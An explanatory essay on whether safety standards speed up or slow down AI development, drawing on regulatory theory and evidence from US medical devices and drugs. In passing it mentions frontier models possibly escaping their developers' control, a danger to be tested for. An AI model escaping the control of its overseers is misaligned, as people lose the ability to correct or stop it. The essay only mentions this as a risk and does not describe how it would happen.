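# Do Safety Standards Speed Up or Slow Down AI Development?

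## What are safety standards, and how could they change the pace of AI?

A safety standard is a shared, written requirement meant to limit harm from a product or from how producers make it. Medicines, cars, aircraft and household wiring have had such standards for decades. Governments and AI companies now disagree over whether the most capable AI systems should have them too, and much of the disagreement is about speed. Some people expect standards to hold the technology back, while others expect them to help it spread, or mainly to keep small companies out. More than one of these expectations could be right, because they concern different things.

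The formal definition of a standard is wider. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, takes its wording from an international guide. It defines a standard as a document, "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". This covers paper sizes and screw threads as well as fire doors. In AI, the requirement of "common and repeated use" excludes a company's private promise to test its own models, however strict. The requirement of "consensus" fits safety less well, because legislatures and agencies often write safety rules over the objections of producers, and people still call those rules standards.

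### The main kinds of standard

Safety standards can be voluntary or legally binding. American desk lamp makers usually send their lamps to a private laboratory for a safety mark because shops want to see one, though no federal law requires it. Binding standards carry penalties for breaking them. Carmakers, for example, must fit seat belts whether or not buyers ask for them.

Safety standards also differ in what they specify. A *design standard* prescribes the method or component, such as a warning sign in a certain colour scheme. A *performance standard* sets the result and leaves the method to the producer, as when an electrical part must pass a test for shock resistance. Both examples come from *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (Coglianese, 2019), a presentation of a US expert committee's work on pipelines, offshore drilling and similar industries. A *process standard*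 covers how an organisation manages risk, such as a rule that a restaurant kitchen must keep a written plan of where food could spoil and log its fridge temperatures. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) uses its title phrase for the binding form of process standard, in which government requires private firms to adopt certain internal management practices.

Coglianese classifies rules by whether they require an action or an outcome, and by whether they target one link in the chain of causes or the final harm. Design standards require an action at one link, and performance standards require an outcome at one link. Process standards require actions, such as analysing risks and writing and revising a plan, that are meant to make managers attend to the final harm. The remaining combination, an outcome aimed at the final harm, is a general duty, such as keeping a workplace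 free from recognised hazards, with liability for anyone who fails.

*Premarket approval* bars anyone from selling a product until a regulator or accredited body has accepted evidence about it, as with prescription drugs. This requirement sets who checks and when, so it can be combined with any of the other kinds of standard. The approving body may inspect a component, a test result or a company's risk plan.

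The distinction between performance and design standards is not always sharp. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, quotes a 1988 US court opinion which observed that a performance standard requiring that a driver can see in the dark is not very different from a design standard requiring lights. Coglianese makes the general point that when only one method can achieve the required result, a performance standard gives no more freedom than a design standard. US policy still favours performance standards. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, presidential orders since the early 1990s have told agencies to specify objectives whenever feasible, on the grounds that firms will then find cheaper ways to comply.

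That preference is hard to apply to AI, because a performance standard needs a measurable result. A regulator can test whether a model helps with a known type of cyberattack, but it is much harder to measure the chance that a future model escapes its developer's control. Coglianese gives hard-to-measure outcomes as one reason to choose process standards, but adds that such standards may cause problems for smaller firms and may be hard for regulators to check. His committee found little systematic evidence on which kind of rule works better, and regulators in all its case studies used several kinds together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers of the most advanced AI have so far made comparatively limited use of the risk-management methods of older industries.

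Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants to combine several kinds of safety standard. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. This is premarket approval, as in aviation, with security requirements and incident reports added. In his November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that whether a developer loses control of a model depends on how carefully it trained the model and how well it can look inside, which is a reason to look beyond the finished product.

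### Three outcomes that "speed" can mean

*Frontier progress* is the rate at which the most capable AI systems improve. *Diffusion* is the spread of existing capabilities to more users and more developers, the companies and other bodies that train AI models. The third outcome is how many developers compete and how much of the market each one holds.

Any of the three can easily change without the others. A rule about the use of AI in hospitals could delay patients' access by years without slowing the leading laboratories. If the leading laboratories did slow down, businesses could still adopt existing models, many of them open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. And a rule that drove out forty small developers might not affect the best system in the world if none of them was going to build it.

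People who emphasize trust expect safety standards to speed up AI adoption, because buyers will not install systems they cannot rely on. Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, makes this case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* (2026). He reports that executives at the council's meetings wanted assurance that AI is reliable, secure and controllable before they could persuade their boards and clients.

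Opponents of regulation expect it to slow frontier progress and lose their country its lead, because companies can't spend the same time and money on both compliance and development. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects their statements and argues against them. US Vice President Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off, and OpenAI and Google made competition with other countries central to their submissions to the US government that year.

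Critics of the large companies expect safety standards to leave fewer, bigger competitors, because leading companies can afford to comply with rules that those behind them can't. Webster (2026), in *AI Has a Frankenstein Dilemma*, asks why AI's creators want Washington to write rules for their laboratories, and why their plan benefits the frontrunners. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei wants to slow a race his own company is winning. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, not to regulation.

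Some people want frontier progress to slow because they think safety work needs the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for capabilities to improve more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. Nearly four years earlier, Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that slowing AI deserved serious thought. She counted requiring safety before specific developments as one way to do it, "which implies slower progress". She also disputed the view that valuable technology is unstoppable, listing cases where she judged that caution had drastically slowed it, including human cloning, nuclear energy and trials of strep A vaccines.

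Much of this rests on the idea of a *race*, in which each developer gains from being ahead and so has reason to give up safety for speed. Suppose two developers would each like to spend two more months on testing, provided the other does the same. If only one of them tests, it loses customers and investors to the other. So both skip the tests, and both end up with a result they like less. Unlike one firm's own restraint, a *common rule* binds every competitor at once, so a firm that tests no longer falls behind for doing so. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that some industry insiders think the race may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. The usual objection to slowing down has the same structure: if careful developers slow down, careless ones will arrive first. Grace sets out this objection before disputing it. Formal models of such races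 make the trade-off exact, but the two-developer example already shows why it matters whom a standard binds.

### How a standard could change the pace

A standard can affect development through several mechanisms, and the mechanism alone does not determine whether development speeds up or slows down. *Taxonomy of Regulatory Types and Their Impacts on Innovation* (McEntaggart, Etienne and colleagues, 2020), a review of the research for the UK government, uses an invented example to show how one rule can set off two mechanisms. The rule requires all research staff to take a long training course. The firm pays for the course, which leaves less money for research this year. Hiring each researcher also becomes more expensive, which changes the firm's plans for later years. Six mechanisms matter most for safety standards.

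#### Delay before sale

If a developer releases a new model generation every six months and a standard adds two months of testing before each release, the effect on the pace of development depends on whether the developer can work on the next model during testing.

Suppose a developer releases a new model every six months, and a safety standard adds two months of testing to each one. If work on the next model can continue during the tests, users get each model two months late, but progress stays at two generations a year. If the next model must wait until the tests are over, the cycle grows to eight months, and progress falls by a quarter, to 1.5 generations a year. The first model comes out at the same time in both cases, but the gap grows with each later model.

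| Model | Release with no standard | Release if testing runs alongside | Release if the next model waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 6 | Month 8 | Month 8 |
| Second | Month 12 | Month 14 | Month 16 |
| Third | Month 18 | Month 20 | Month 24 |
| Fourth | Month 24 | Month 26 | Month 32 |

If work on the next model stops for *w* months in each cycle, the developer completes 12 ÷ (6 + *w*) generations a year, or about 1.7 with a one-month wait.

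So *w* is the number that matters for frontier progress, and the length of the tests only sets a limit on it. Shared staff and computers raise *w*, because engineers who are preparing evidence for a regulator aren't training the next model. A failed test also raises it if the developer has to retrain the model. The scope of the rule may matter more than either. Amodei wrote in June that AI models now produce most of the code at major AI companies, so each generation helps build the next. If a standard forbids only the sale of a new model, the developer can still use it internally during the tests, but a standard that also forbids internal use takes away that tool and brings the case closer to the right-hand column.

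When a developer tests each model for two months while developing the next, it loses two months of sales only once, at the start. Every launch is delayed equally, so each model still has six months as the developer's newest on sale. This assumes that rivals face the same delay. If they don't, the developer is two months behind them at every launch.

The example assumes that each generation brings an equal gain. In practice, a laboratory that has to wait would keep running small experiments and buying computers, and its next model would probably be somewhat better as a result. A quarter is therefore closer to an upper limit on the slowdown from this standard than to a forecast.

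The length of the testing period can also change. Abiri reports that the US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after a 1992 law and later reforms gave the agency fixed timetables and fees from drug companies. In China, he reports, the search company Baidu's chatbot waited roughly six months for its security assessment, but most leading models later cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standardized.

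#### Fixed compliance cost

The *fixed compliance cost* is the part of the cost of meeting a rule that does not grow with the size of the firm. Suppose that audits, documents and a small compliance team cost any developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a large firm with revenue of $10 billion, and 25% for a small firm with revenue of $20 million. If both put half their revenue into research, the cost equals 0.1% of the large firm's research budget and 50% of the small firm's. A charge of 1% of revenue would instead cost the large firm $100 million and the small one $200,000, and neither would gain an advantage.

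This is the main reason to expect standards to favour *incumbents*, firms already established in a market when a rule arrives. In *Regulation and Innovation*, an evidence review for the UK's innovation agency, Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah (2025) agree that small firms have fewer resources for compliance. They also list ways to reduce the cost, such as building in the requirements early and using compliance software.

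Costs of this size probably have little effect on frontier progress. Abiri cites an OpenAI analysis according to which a single very large data centre could cost $100 billion, and a company that can compete at that level will not drop out over $5 million. The firms at risk are smaller ones that adapt existing models or train modest ones. If they close, AI will spread more slowly and fewer companies will compete. A threshold like the one in Amodei's proposal spares them the cost, but a growing developer faces the full cost as soon as it crosses the threshold, which gives it some reason to stay just below.

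#### Trust that raises demand

A hospital that wants to buy an AI system cannot easily find out whether it is safe. The seller's assurance is little help, because a seller with a bad product would say the same thing. If an outside body checks all sellers against one requirement, the buyer has some independent evidence, and sales that would otherwise have fallen through can go ahead. McEntaggart and colleagues found this argument in the research on liability, data protection and information security. They also found the opposing argument that customers may want a product less when firms make it harder to use for the sake of security.

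A standard that builds trust in AI would directly affect its diffusion. It could also indirectly speed up frontier development, because more sales bring in more money for research. Advocates of a slower pace should find this awkward, since the standard could speed up the very systems it was meant to restrain. The size of either effect is hard to estimate. The executives in the Council on Foreign Relations article were describing what they would need before they deployed more AI, and people who say this do not always buy when they get it.

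#### Shared knowledge

To write a standard, experts from competing firms have to put down what they know. *Standards and Innovation* (Abdul-Rahman and Ozusaglam, 2025), a companion to the review on regulation, describes how a firm that was not at the forefront can then read the document and adopt in months what others learned over years. Common connections also help. Keyboards, mice and printers came with many incompatible plugs before the USB standard let any maker build for every computer.

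In AI, the equivalent would be a common test for dangerous capabilities or a common format for reporting incidents. A small developer could use the test without inventing it, which favours diffusion and new competitors. But openness also means that leading developers give up some of the advantage of knowing more than their rivals, and therefore some of the reward for finding things out.

#### Redirected research

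Firms do research to comply with rules. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah distinguish *compliance innovation*, new products and processes that meet a rule, from *circumventive innovation*, new ways of escaping it, which they associate with rules of narrow scope. They also discuss the Porter hypothesis, proposed by the economist Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde in 1995, that well-designed environmental rules can stimulate innovation and make firms more competitive.

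The hypothesis often appears in arguments that AI rules would have no drawbacks. Abiri calls environmental regulation perhaps the strongest evidence against a trade-off between rules and innovation. But a rule can lead to more inventions and still slow the technology it regulates. If a rule on exhaust gases leads engineers to invent better filters, the engine itself may improve more slowly because those engineers used to work on it. Most of the recent findings that Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah report concern "green innovation", which would increase even if rules only redirected researchers from other work. The effect on frontier AI progress depends on whether safety research also makes AI more capable. If it does, moving researchers to safety need not slow progress much. If it doesn't, each researcher who moves slows the frontier a bit, which those who share Amodei's view would count as a benefit.

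#### Commitment to one technical path

A standard can stay in use after the reasons for it are gone. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which typists kept because other typists used it. Abdul-Rahman and Ozusaglam report a general concern that established standards draw effort towards known technology and leave less room for radical change. They also cite work by Knut Blind and co-authors, in which formal standards seemed to make innovation less efficient in stable markets but helped in uncertain ones by giving firms some direction.

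Because AI is so uncertain, regulators can also focus on the wrong thing. Amodei says this is why Anthropic asked only for transparency in 2023 and 2024. He thinks a detailed law written then might have created pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. Design standards carry most of this risk. A rule that required one type of safety filter would keep developers using it after someone had found a better method. Performance standards also carry some risk, since developers may train their models to pass the required test, which Coglianese compares to "teaching to the test" in schools.

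### How researchers measure the effect

Researchers can't observe innovation directly, so they count things that tend to accompany it, most commonly patents, new products or firms entering a market, and money invested. Each of these measures is reasonable for some industries but can be misleading for AI.

Patents record only the inventions that someone chose to patent. Abdul-Rahman and Ozusaglam cite evidence that patenting and writing standards compete for the same staff and money, so firms that help write standards may patent less. A fall in patents after a standard is introduced might then show only that engineers had moved to committee work. A rise can also be hard to interpret. Abiri describes a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by US export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. This may mean that the controls did no harm, or equally that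 the companies were working hard to replace what they had lost.

Patents are also a poor guide to what an AI model can do. Developers keep much of what matters secret, including training data, the details of training and the finished model's internal numbers, and they publish other methods instead of patenting them. A great improvement may come from a larger training run with no patentable idea. Patent offices also normally publish applications eighteen months after filing, by which time the developer in the example above would have released three more generations. Scores on common tests are a better guide. Abiri uses one such measure, a website where people vote on the answers of competing models, to show that the lead of the best US model over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This is evidence that Chinese models were catching up, but it does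 not by itself show how fast the leading models were improving.

Entry counts give every entrant equal weight. By March 2025, according to Abiri, 346 generative AI services had completed registration in China. This figure is some evidence of diffusion under a binding rule but not of progress at the frontier, because a simple customer-service chatbot adds as much to it as the country's best model. A fall in entries is also ambiguous, because the missing products may have been good ones whose makers could not afford to comply, or bad ones that the rule was meant to stop.

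Investment is an input, and a firm can invest more yet produce less. Comparisons of investment also depend on which firms are compared. Abiri cites figures for the British financial regulator's "sandbox", a scheme in which selected firms try out new products under supervision. Firms that completed testing received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers outside. But the regulator had chosen the participants, and investors might have backed the same firms anyway. In a separate study that Abiri also cites, Giulio Cornelli and colleagues estimated the increase in funding at 15%.

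*Difference-in-differences* is a common way to deal with this. It compares the change in a group subject to a rule with the change in a similar group that is not. Suppose makers of one type of medical device launched 100 products a year before a new rule and 80 after it. Over the same period, makers of a similar device not covered by the rule went from 100 to 90, perhaps because of a recession. Subtracting this fall of 10 from the first group's fall of 20 gives an estimated effect of 10 fewer launches a year.

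The method assumes that without the rule both groups would have changed by the same amount, which nobody can fully check. It also gives the wrong result if the rule affects the second group. For example, if the first group of companies moved its engineers to the second type of device, launches of that type would be higher than without the rule, and the subtraction would exaggerate the damage.

Simple comparisons between countries are even weaker evidence. Europe has stricter digital rules than the United States and fewer large technology companies, and people often link the two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri follows here, attributes the gap far more to Europe's shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets than to its digital rules. A comparison at a single date cannot separate the effects of these factors from the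 effect of regulation.

Even difference-in-differences is hard to apply at the AI frontier, because there are only a handful of developers and each watches and copies the others. If a standard bound all of them on the same day, there would be no similar group to compare them with. A standard that bound only some would also change how the rest behaved, since they would be competing against slower rivals.

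## Does testing before sale slow innovation? Evidence from medical devices and drugs

Medicine offers some of the comparisons that we lack for frontier AI. For decades the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed medical products before firms can sell them, and it has changed its requirements for some products but not for similar ones. Europe has let firms sell many of the same products after much less testing. Strict review seems to have reduced the number of new products and of firms that make them. But for heart stents, at least, the required tests also produced information that doctors used and that nobody would otherwise have collected.

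### What happened when US devices moved to lighter review

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, with very different requirements.

| Class | Usual requirement before sale | Average cost to the firm | Devices that later moved down a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| III (high risk) | Premarket approval, based on clinical evidence | $75 million | Soft contact lenses, spinal fusion devices |
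| II (moderate risk) | Evidence that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | $24 million, and ten months' delay | Hospital beds, ventilator tubing |
| I (low risk) | Registration of the firm's facility | Little | |

The cost figures come from a 2010 survey of about 200 mostly young companies, which may have had reason to report high costs.

The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class once it understands the risks better. Moving from Class III to Class II replaces demanding premarket approval with a less demanding review, and moving from Class II to Class I usually ends review before sale. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) compared device types that the FDA moved with similar ones that it did not.

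Twelve device types in his main sample moved from Class III to Class II. He left out moves that companies had asked for, because a company is most likely to ask when it has a product waiting. The FDA's own decisions were hard to predict. Daily-wear soft contact lenses waited about ten years, largely because the evidence for moving them was in confidential applications. New legislation prompted most of the moves from Class II to Class I, which came in two batches in 1996 and 1998.

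The simple version of difference-in-differences studies one rule that changes on one date, but device types moved on many dates. A device type that moved in 1994 is a poor comparison for one that moved in 1999, because its patents may still be rising in response to its own move. Rogers therefore built a separate dataset for each device type that moved, with its own comparison devices, and then "stacked" the datasets to estimate an average effect. He used three kinds of comparison devices: those with similar patent numbers before the move, those with similar medical uses, and those the FDA moved only later. Extended-wear lenses, for example, stayed in Class III and served as a comparison for daily lenses. The moved devices and their comparison devices had followed similar trends in the decade before each move.

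These are the results of his preferred comparison, per device type and year:

| Move | Outcome | Before | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| III to II | Patents filed | 8.25 | +11.6 (about 140%) |
| III to II | New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 (about 315%) |
| III to II | Entry by firms with no earlier FDA submission | 0.07 | +0.42 (600%) |
| III to II | Entry by firms already making other devices | 0.28 | +1.38 (about 490%) |
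| II to I | Patents filed | 16.5 | +10.4 (63%, not statistically significant) |
| II to I | New firms filing patents | 7.45 | +5.4 (72%) |
| II to I | Price of procedures that use the device | $147 | −32% |

The 600% increase started from a low base. Before the move, a typical device type attracted a new firm about once every fourteen years, and afterwards about once every two years. Firms that already made other devices added three times as many entries as new firms did. Lighter review did bring in newcomers, but most of the extra competitors in the FDA's records were companies already familiar with the agency.

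Submissions rose immediately, while patents rose gradually over several years. Rogers suggests that firms had already developed products that had not been worth the cost of approval, and that some brought over devices they were already selling in Europe. That part of the increase is the spread of existing products. The slower rise in patents looks more like new research, and later patents also received two to three times as many citations. However, his keyword search for patents was broad, and the estimated increase shrank by about a third when he used a language model to remove patents that did not describe a device.

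The size of the price fall is also uncertain. When Rogers used a language model to match devices to procedures, he estimated a fall of 0.32 on a logarithmic scale, or about 27%. When he used matches made by professional medical coders, the estimate was 0.14, or about 13%. Prices fell in both cases, probably because of the new competition. He found no clear price change after moves from Class III to Class II, but he could link only three of those twelve device types to any price.

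After a move from Class III to Class II, submissions rose by about 850% among the quarter of firms with the least experience of FDA review, against about 50% among the most experienced. Rogers explains this with a model of delay. In the model, a device earns a profit of *π* a year, and each year of waiting multiplies the value of future profits by *δ*, because money later is worth less and newer products replace old ones. A device that the firm can sell at once is worth *π* ÷ (1 − *δ*), and a device that it must wait *t* years to sell is worth *δ*<sup>*t*</sup> times that. With *δ* at 0.9, a one-year wait reduces the value by 10% and a two-year wait reduces it by 19%. Newcomers wait longer, so they gain more when the wait is removed.

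The loss is much greater for products that age quickly. With *δ* at 0.5, which might seem reasonable for an AI model, a one-year wait halves the product's value. However, the formula assumes that the product ages while it waits, which is less true if a rule delays every rival equally.

### Safety, lawsuits and the age of the product

Rogers concludes that serious harm did not increase overall, which is a generous reading of his numbers for devices that left Class III. In his preferred comparison, reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year per device type, from a base of one every four years. The other two comparisons showed increases of about the same size, but they were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. These are raw counts. Several times as many devices were on sale, so more people presumably used them, and reports would then have risen even if each device was as safe as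 before. Rogers had too few links to medical procedures to correct for this, so nobody can tell from his data whether the average device became riskier.

For devices that moved from Class II to Class I, he found the opposite. Hospitalisations were 61 to 71% lower than he would have expected without the move, and the chance that a device type had at least one patent mentioning safety in a given year roughly doubled.

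In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Matthew Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, questioned the evidence on harm in an earlier version of the study, pointing to the very low counts before the moves. In the current version, the preferred estimate is a fall of 1.77 hospitalisations a year for device types that had averaged 0.14. A count cannot fall below zero, so nearly all of this must reflect a rise among the comparison devices. Fiedler suspected a change in the records. The FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as many device types moved to Class I. If the comparison devices attracted more of these reports, they would seem to have become more dangerous for reasons unrelated to review. Similar trends before 1996 do little to rule this out, because the counts were so low.

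Rogers now answers part of this objection. Reports from people other than manufacturers, which the 1996 change did not affect, also fell. Recalls eventually fell by about half relative to the comparison devices, but the recall data start only in 2000, after both batches had moved. Safety probably improved, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

Rogers attributes the improvement in safety after the regulator stopped checking these products to legal liability. In the 1990s, FDA clearance of a Class II device often protected its maker from lawsuits in state courts. A firm whose device moved to Class I lost this protection, and so had more reason to prevent injuries. If this is right, large firms should improve most, because a small firm facing enormous damages can go bankrupt and leave most of them unpaid (economists call such a firm "judgment-proof"). Large firms did increase their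 safety patents most, and serious events fell less among small firms.

The FDA provided a later test in 2015, when it moved to Class I more than 200 further device types, most of which had already lost their legal protection. This time Rogers found no change in safety. The 1990s moves are harder to interpret because the Supreme Court had weakened the protection for Class II devices in 1996, two years before the second batch moved. Those firms might therefore have faced part of the extra liability even without a change of class.

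Liability can also discourage innovation. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah cite research suggesting that strict liability may deter radical innovation, while moderate liability can encourage it by making customers more confident. Rogers's results also suggest that liability discourages some innovation. The number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years of the 2015 moves, which did not add to firms' legal exposure, but rose by a statistically insignificant 14% in the two years after the 1990s moves. He suggests that small firms could be required to carry insurance, so that an insurer with money at stake would check their safety.

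Lighter review also seems to have been safer for older products. Rogers dated each device type from its first clinical study, patent or FDA submission, then measured how the share of reports that were serious changed after a move to a lower class. On average, the change was harmful for young device types and beneficial for old ones. The estimated turning point was about 30 years for moves from Class III to Class II and 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I. These thresholds are rough, because when he used the number of serious reports instead of their share, the link with age was borderline for Class III and could easily have been chance for Class II. The general idea is still plausible, since once engineers know how a product fails, they can write the lessons into standards, and a full review of each new version adds less.

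However, the gains in innovation after moves from Class III were largest for younger device types. Strict review therefore seems to reduce innovation most in the same products where it improves safety most. More than 80% of Class III device types are over 30 years old, and Rogers sees many candidates for lighter review among them. Fiedler doubts that the results would apply to the rest of Class III, because the devices the FDA chose to move were very different.

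### Why the first device of its kind waits longest

There may also be no established way to assess a new kind of product. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) compared the first high-risk device of each kind with later ones. The first device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in FDA review, which implies a wait of about 28 months, compared with 21 for later devices. She estimated that the extra delay cost upwards of 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

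Earlier studies had found the opposite for drugs, where pioneers got through review faster than later entrants. This affects how much a firm gains from being first. Stern explained in a 2013 discussion on the website of IGERT, a US graduate training programme, that approval shortens the time a pioneering device has the market to itself but lengthens it for a pioneering drug.

Stern found that approval times for new devices had little to do with how novel the technology was. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives her example of implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms. The FDA first approved one in 1985. From 1998, some modified versions received a new product code, the agency's label for a device type, and those versions were also delayed, even though reviewers had more than a decade of experience with the technology. There seems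 to have been no settled view of which tests a firm should run and how the agency should judge the results.

Published guidance made a large difference. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that Stern found approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, across nine kinds of device for which the FDA issued formal guidance. The reduction was 6.6 months for drug-coated stents but only 2.8 months for heart valves, according to FDAnews. Some of this may come from practice, since an agency is likely to write guidance after it has handled a few applications, but practice alone would not easily explain the defibrillators.

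The pioneer in effect does part of the work of getting its rivals approved. The agency learns from the first application what to require, and the next firm can see those requirements. China's chatbot approvals followed a similar pattern, speeding up after Baidu's long wait. Letting another firm go first may make sense for a firm with little money. In Stern's data, the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. She recommends that the FDA meet developers early enough to write its criteria before the first application arrives.

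### Europe had more stents, but doctors knew less about them

Coronary stents are small mesh tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries. The FDA required evidence that a stent was safe and effective, usually from a large randomised trial. In the European Union, private bodies certified safety and basic performance, which often required only a much smaller trial. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used this difference to study the benefits and drawbacks of testing.

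| Coronary stents, 2004–2013 | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of products on sale | 11 | 39 |
| Products with a published trial before entry | 86% | 20% |
| Typical number of patients in those trials | 1,313 | 280 |
| Typical total length of those trials | 28 months | 19 months |

Stents sold in both Europe and the United States reached the United States ten months later on average, and the more advanced drug-coated ones seventeen months later. About four fifths of the European products never reached the United States, but these made up only 23% of the stents that European doctors used. The extra trial time came mostly from recruiting more patients, since follow-up usually took a year for either market.

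American trials would be a waste if doctors learned nothing useful from them. Grennan and Town tested whether doctors did learn from them by studying stents that were already on sale in Europe while their makers ran trials for the FDA. European doctors could follow the results at conferences and in journals. Over two years, use of these stents rose to about 2.7 times its starting level, relative to the number of patients whose doctors examined their arteries but did not fit a stent. Use also became less volatile, as expected if doctors were making up their minds. Both changes were much weaker for stents that were not in American trials, and stent use in the United States, where the trials were already over, stayed roughly flat.

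Manufacturers chose which stents to put through American trials, and they chose better ones on average. That could explain why doctors preferred those stents from the start, but it doesn't as easily explain why the preference grew as evidence accumulated. Trials also didn't always help the stents they tested. Johnson & Johnson acquired a stent called CoStar after promising early results in small samples. The full trial then showed that CoStar was less effective than existing stents, and its European market share collapsed.

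Grennan and Town estimated the best amount of testing using a model in which longer trials reduce uncertainty but also delay products and keep some off the market. They found that total benefits to patients, hospitals and manufacturers in the EU would have been 5 to 8% higher if trials had been at least six months longer. In a later article for the LSE Business Review, they put the gain at 3 to 7% and the best trial length at 16 to 17 months longer. American requirements were statistically indistinguishable from the best policy in their model.

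More testing is beneficial in this model because stents varied a lot in quality and doctors learned almost nothing about them from ordinary use. A cardiologist sees a limited number of patients, and nobody systematically linked each stent to what happened to the patient afterwards, so trials were the only good source of information. If data collected after sale were as informative as trials and cost nothing extra, the estimated benefits would rise by 19%, because patients could have early access as well as good evidence. Europe also relied to some extent on American rules. The model implies that European benefits would have been 6.4% lower if the United States had tested as little as the EU.

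These results are more about how well stents worked than whether they were dangerous. Grennan and Town looked for an unsafe stent on the European market and did not find one. They also took the existing products as given, so their calculation leaves out any stent that nobody invented because approval was too expensive. Rogers came closer to measuring that loss, but did not measure what doctors learned from the tests. The two studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to.

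The EU has since tightened its device rules. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of their effects, notes that until recently the claim that the resulting delays reduced innovation rested largely on manufacturers' self-reports. It describes a 2026 economic model in which a longer assessment leaves less protected time on the market, because a patent runs from the date of filing. In that model, three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would increase development effort for the European market by about 13%. A regulator could therefore offset some of the incentive lost to delay by extending protection, at least where patents matter.

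### The 1962 drug law and the argument over its cost

From 1938, American drug manufacturers had to show that a new drug was safe, and they could sell it unless the FDA objected within a fixed period. Then thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, caused severe birth defects. The FDA had kept it off the US market under the existing law, but the scandal helped bring about amendments in 1962 that also required proof of effectiveness, removed the time limit on the FDA and gave it control over clinical trials.

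Firms introduced far fewer new drugs after 1962. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) counted drugs with a chemical formula not sold before. Firms introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate what would have happened without the law, he fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962:

*n* = *a* + *bX* + *cP* − *kN*

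Here *n* is the number of new drugs in a year, *X* measures prescriptions sold about two years earlier, *P* measures spending on doctors at that time, and *N* is the number of new drugs already introduced since 1945. The idea is that firms want more drug formulas when the market grows and fewer when they already have enough. The equation fitted the earlier years well and predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, about 25 more than appeared. Peltzman attributed the entire fall to the amendments.

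Peltzman then tried to value the loss. If exaggerated claims had misled doctors before 1962, demand for a typical new drug should have dropped as they learned the truth. He found that demand four years after launch differed little from demand soon after launch, and concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. Summarizing these estimates, Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that consumers saved roughly $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, lost $300 to $400 million from having fewer drugs and less information, and lost another $50 million from weaker competition. Peltzman compared the net effect to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases.

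Seidman describes Senate hearings in 1973 at which the FDA objected that the decline in new drugs had begun before the law. The number had fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed, but Peltzman's equation accounts for that fall. The FDA's better point was that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. If so, the law had mainly stopped minor ones. Peltzman replied that the agency's definition of importance was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a significant change.

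Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, also criticized measuring a drug's worth by its sales, because doctors often prescribe badly. This is a serious problem for the cost estimate, since steady demand over four years may mean either that a drug works or that doctors still can't tell whether it does. The stent evidence makes the second explanation more credible, because even specialists learned little from ordinary use.

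Nelson demanded that Peltzman name a single valuable drug that Americans were missing. Peltzman, an economist, mostly declined, but he mentioned two British heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. The pharmacologist William Wardell later made the medical case in detail, and in 1974 the FDA retracted its earlier denials that American patients were missing useful drugs. The agency had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because one sceptical official could block them. Practolol, however, severely damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

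Thalidomide itself probably made companies and doctors more careful, whatever the law required, which further weakens the estimate. Peltzman's comparison with Britain helps address this problem, because thalidomide had been sold there and the British had at least as much reason for caution. American firms introduced 1.13 new drugs for every British one in 1960–61 and 0.52 in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. Peltzman thought this understated the law's effect, since British firms also developed drugs for the American market. The law seems to have roughly halved the flow of new drugs, but it is much less certain whether patients were worse off as a result.

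#### Can approval create a market?

Peltzman also explained how the law might instead have led firms to develop more new drugs, by giving buyers independent tests they could trust. A private tester would struggle to sell its results to buyers, because people who hadn't paid would soon learn them. It could charge the drug companies instead, but then buyers might not trust it. A public regulator that excludes bad drugs could solve both problems.

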